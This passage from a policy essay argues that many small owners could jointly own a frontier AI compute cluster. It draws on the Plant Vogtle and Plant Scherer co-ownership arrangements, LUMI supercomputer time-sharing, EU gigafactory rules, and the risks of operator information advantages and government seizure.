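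There is little sign of this in public models so far. Epoch AI found that the gap widened slightly between October 2025 and June 2026. But by Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, about a year after Anthropic supposedly began pulling away. Followers can use the leaders' public models in their own research and train on those models' outputs, so part of the acceleration may spread to them. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers, and other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. dprkay reads the graph as one large jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a milder acceleration.

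But the frontier also includes models that haven't been released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at released models can still see that single jump followed by the old rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear when the graph includes models Anthropic uses internally. Raschka measures his delays against public models, so an owner who is 93 days behind the best public model could be considerably further behind the best model in existence, and that gap could grow without changing the published figure.

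Faster progress could still help holders who only need to reach a fixed level of capability, if the new methods spread. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, so the cost of a given capability might fall even faster. However, Anthropic does not want to share the methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

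## Many owners of one large cluster

Small owners who can't keep up with the frontier alone could buy one large cluster together. The argument for reconcentration therefore has a gap, because large clusters need not have few owners. The benefits of linking many chips, keeping them busy and employing experienced engineers come from the cluster's size, so ten owners with a tenth each would benefit as much as a single owner. Cheap credit is an exception, because it depends on the borrower. Electricity suppliers have long shared power plants that most of them could not have built alone.

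### Four owners of a nuclear plant

Plant Vogtle in Georgia has four nuclear reactors and four owners. Georgia Power, which belongs to the investor-owned Southern Company, has the largest share. The other owners are Oglethorpe Power, which belongs to 38 local electricity cooperatives; MEAG, which supplies 49 municipal utilities; and the city of Dalton. The shares below come from Oglethorpe's *Form S-4 Registration Statement* (2025). The last two columns apply the voting thresholds that Oglethorpe's *Form 10-K* gives for the construction of the two newest reactors, Units 3 and 4.

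| Owner | Share | Capacity | Could block a 90% vote alone | Could block a 67% vote alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Power | 45.7% | 2,167 MW | Yes | Yes |
| Oglethorpe Power | 30.0% | 1,423 MW | Yes | No |
| MEAG | 22.7% | 1,076 MW | Yes | No |
| Dalton | 1.6% | 76 MW | No | No |

Owners with a combined stake of at least 90% had to agree to replace the main contractor, or to continue construction after certain setbacks. Important changes to the main contracts needed 67%. The three smaller owners together hold 54.3%, so they could block such a change but needed Georgia Power to pass one.

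Each owner pays its share of the costs and receives the same share of the electricity. An owner that misses a payment temporarily loses its right to the electricity. Georgia Power has "sole authority and responsibility" for operating the plant and decides how much the plant produces at any time. However, any other owner can reject a large optional improvement.

The same four owners share two coal units at Plant Scherer on different terms. Georgia Power operates the units but owns only 8.4% of them, while Oglethorpe owns 60%. Each owner decides when to use its share of the capacity and can arrange its own long-term coal purchases. The owners also have limited rights to reject the operator's budgets and substitute their own. An operator therefore doesn't have to be the main owner, and several owners can each decide when to use their share of a single plant.

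Small utilities also financed a very expensive project this way. Oglethorpe's 30% of Units 3 and 4 cost about $8.3 billion. Lenders could trust it with that much because its member cooperatives must pay their share of Oglethorpe's costs whether or not a plant produces any power, under contracts that now run until 2085. If one member defaults, the others must cover the debt. The US Department of Energy also agreed to guarantee up to $4.7 billion of the loans. Chip owners could sign similar contracts, but lenders would have less reason to rely on them, because an AI developer's customers can leave whenever they like. Most of the cooperatives' customers can't switch electricity suppliers.

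### What the smaller owners could decide when costs rose

In August 2018 Georgia Power raised the budget for Units 3 and 4 by $2.3 billion and decided not to seek its regulator's permission to charge customers for its share of the increase. This triggered a vote in which Oglethorpe alone could have stopped the project, and Oglethorpe demanded a cap on costs. *Georgia owners to continue Plant Vogtle project, with conditions* (Kempner and Ondieki, 2018) describes two days of negotiations, after which all four owners voted to continue without a cap.

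The smaller owners got Georgia Power to pay more than its share of large overruns. Oglethorpe would pay its usual 30% of the first $800 million, 24.5% of the next $800 million and 19% of the $500 million after that, which could save it up to $99 million. Beyond $2.1 billion, each smaller owner could freeze its spending by giving Georgia Power part of its stake. World Nuclear News' *Vogtle owners vote to continue construction* reports that, in return, the owners would no longer vote when the estimated cost rose, and Georgia Power could cancel the project whenever it chose. The owners would still vote on some other setbacks, such as a further delay of a year or more.

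By June 2022 the budget had risen by another $3.4 billion, according to Capitol Beat's *Oglethorpe Power freezes its costs to complete Plant Vogtle* (2022). Oglethorpe tried to freeze its spending, but Georgia Power replied that the project had not reached the agreed cost at which Oglethorpe could do so. WABE's *Georgia Power will pay $413 million to settle lawsuit over nuclear reactor* reports that Oglethorpe put that threshold at $19.2 billion and Georgia Power at $20.48 billion. Georgia Power also argued that it should not have to pay for overruns caused by COVID-19, according to the broadcaster GPB. All three smaller owners sued.

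In the settlement, Georgia Power agreed to pay about two-thirds of Oglethorpe's costs above the lower figure, and Oglethorpe kept its 30% stake in the new reactors. By the settlement's figures, Oglethorpe's share of those costs was about $525 million. If it had frozen its spending, its stake would have fallen to roughly 27.5%. MEAG also kept its full stake, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that it promised to vote to continue the project unless completion slipped past the end of 2025.

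The smaller owners therefore had real power while they could block construction, and they traded some of it for protection against overruns. That protection could have concentrated ownership, because an owner that used it had to give part of its stake to the operator. The dispute over the trigger also shows that a careless definition can be costly, so a group of chip owners would need to define in advance what counts as a cost, a large run or a delay.

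### How owners divide time on a supercomputer

The European supercomputer LUMI, in Finland, already works much like the coal units at Scherer. LUMI's *Resource allocation* explains that half of the machine belongs to EuroHPC and half to a group of countries, each with a share based on what it paid. Each country allots its share by its own rules, so the countries don't have to agree on which projects get time. EuroHPC allots its half through scientific peer review, with up to 20% of that half available to companies.

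Its successor, LUMI-AI, should open in the second half of 2027. EuroHPC owns it and six countries host it. According to CSC's *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*, EuroHPC is paying half of the €387.8 million contract and the host countries are paying the other half. Norway is contributing €20.4 million, equal to about 5% of the contract's value. Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026) says Norway will get more computing power in return than its most powerful national machine provides. Newer hardware may explain part of this, but a small country clearly gains by buying into a larger machine. LUMI-AI is still far from frontier scale, since its contract is worth only about a tenth of the cost of the hardware needed to complete a run of Grok 4's size in 100 days.

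The EU is also planning larger sites, which it calls AI gigafactories. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), frontier models are expected to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as Europe's largest AI supercomputers have. A consortium would run each gigafactory under an agreement that sets out each member's role, and would have to last at least five years. The Council's draft of the law allowed the EU to contribute by buying guaranteed computing time in advance, worth up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment. Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) notes that European startups would receive this time. The EU could therefore decide who uses part of the machine without operating it.

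Investors who jointly own a private data centre seldom divide its computing power among themselves. The outside investors in Meta's Louisiana and Texas sites, for example, will receive a share of the rent, while Meta uses the computing power.

### Terms that would keep control with the owners

Suppose ten owners each pay $600 million for a tenth of a $6 billion cluster that could complete a run of Grok 4's size in 100 days. If each owner has reserved computing time, it can decide how to use its share without asking the others. It could use a tenth of the chips all year or the whole cluster for 36.5 days. Either would provide about 36% of the FLOP needed for the Grok 4 run.

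Owners could also pool their time. Three would have enough for the full run, but using the whole cluster would stop the other seven's work for 100 days. Four owners could avoid this by using only their own 40% of the chips for 250 days, close to the 8.6 months that Epoch AI considers the best length for a run. So some owners could train a very large model without a vote while the rest did other work. A run five times as large would take all ten owners 500 days, so the group would soon have to buy more chips to stay near the frontier.

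Owners would still need to vote on runs that require other owners' time on the cluster, and might want a vote on any run they considered dangerous. With ten equal owners and a 67% threshold, seven must agree and four can block. With a 90% threshold, nine must agree and any two can block, which protects a minority but also lets two owners hold out for payment. If shares are unequal, any owner who acquires 34% can block every proposal under the 67% rule, as Georgia Power could at Vogtle.

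To prevent this, the owners could limit the share that any one party may hold, and give one another the first chance to buy a stake. The limit would have to cover leases as well as sales, because a laboratory can direct chips it doesn't own. The gigafactory law is less strict, requiring only that people or companies established in the EU keep control of the coordinator that represents the consortium. That would keep out a foreign buyer, but not a large European one.

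A right to withdraw is harder to design. An owner can't remove a tenth of the chips without damaging the cluster for everyone, so withdrawal would usually mean selling the stake and keeping a copy of any model the owner helped to train. If the operator is the only buyer, each departure concentrates ownership. An easy exit also worries lenders. A member of Oglethorpe can leave only if somebody with a good credit rating takes over its payments. JEA, a Florida utility that had agreed to buy part of MEAG's power from Vogtle and cover some of the construction costs, went to court to get out of the contract. Chips wear out or become outdated much sooner than reactors do, so a cluster's owners could let members leave every four or five years, when the group has to decide whether to buy new hardware.

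### Equal access and separation

The law could also limit how companies use the large clusters they already own. Narechania and Sitaraman would require cloud companies to serve all customers at uniform, published prices and to treat their own AI laboratories no better than anyone else's. But a published price doesn't help a small developer if other customers have already reserved the chips for several years. While chips remain scarce, the rule would have to set aside some capacity for newcomers. It would also need an exception for jointly owned clusters, or their owners could not reserve time for themselves.

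A stricter rule would ban cloud companies from developing models. Narechania and Sitaraman compare this to a 1906 American law that barred railways, with one exception, from carrying goods for companies in which they had a stake. They think separation is easier to enforce than equal access, because a regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business, not how it treats each customer. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists other versions, such as making large technology companies sell their cloud businesses or stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers.

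Under separation, Anthropic would no longer rent chips from companies with competing models, but an independent cloud company could still lease all its chips to Anthropic. Narechania and Sitaraman recognise that a separated company could still choose its customers or overcharge them, and they see an equal-access rule as a useful addition. Both rules would make the market fairer for developers who can pay, but neither would give small holders a share of the chips or a vote on their use. Narechania and Sitaraman's proposal for a research cloud owned jointly by universities, nonprofits and government would give small holders both.

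### Where joint control could fail

The operator will know much more about the cluster than its owners do. Don Grace, an engineer monitoring the Vogtle project for the staff of Georgia's utility regulator, warned in *Public Disclosure Direct Testimony of Don Grace* (2021) that the official forecasts were unreliable. He found that the expected date for loading fuel into Unit 3 had slipped by nine months over a period of ten and a half. He predicted that the units would be seven to nine months late, or more, and would cost about $2 billion more than the approved $17.1 billion. The units were actually 20 and 17 months late, and the cost estimate had reached $20.57 billion by the time MEAG settled its lawsuit.

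Independent monitoring therefore reduces the problem but can't remove it. Vogtle's owners hired their own adviser, whom Georgia Power could not dismiss without another owner's support. Computing time should be easier to check than construction, because software can record which jobs ran on which chips. The owners could also forbid the operator to train its own models, which would remove its main reason to favour itself. They would still struggle to tell whether a run failed because of bad luck or the operator's mistakes.

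Owners may also give up control when prices rise. At the average rent that Anthropic agreed to pay for the Colossus chips in June 2026, an owner could earn back the $600 million stake in less than ten months, not counting the cost of electricity and staff. But some may still keep control. Oglethorpe kept its full stake in Vogtle partly because its members needed more power. An owner with plenty of its own work for the chips, such as a group of hospitals or universities, has a similar reason to keep them, unlike an investor who only wants a return.

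If lifting a limit on leasing took a 90% vote, two owners out of ten could keep it in force. But if nearly all the owners preferred the rent, they could vote to lift it. Requiring an outsider's consent could make this harder. Oglethorpe, for instance, could need the Department of Energy's approval to transfer its stake before the reactors were running. A government or charity that helped finance a cluster could demand the same right in return, but it would then hold some of the control that the owners wanted to keep. Of the objections to joint ownership, the temptation to lease or sell is the hardest to answer.

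Slow voting is a smaller problem. Vogtle's owners extended their deadline several times and took until late September 2018 to settle a question that arose in August. If frontier runs grow fivefold a year, the leading run would grow by about 30% during a two-month delay. But the owners could keep using their reserved time while they argued, and would rarely need a vote for ordinary work. During a run, the operator has to make most decisions alone, because a large cluster can have several failures an hour. Letting the operator decide avoids most delays, but it requires the owners to trust the operator more.

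Joint ownership also offers little protection against the government that controls the site, which can cut off the power or seize the chips whatever the contract says. Having foreign governments among the owners might deter it. Finland, for example, would have to take LUMI-AI from EuroHPC and five partner countries. Owners could also spread a cluster across several countries, which the gigafactory law allows, and well-connected sites can train together with little loss. Copies of the trained models stored abroad would survive a seizure, but the owners would lose the means to train new ones. Ten American owners with sites in ten states would be safer from a hostile governor, but would still depend on the federal government.
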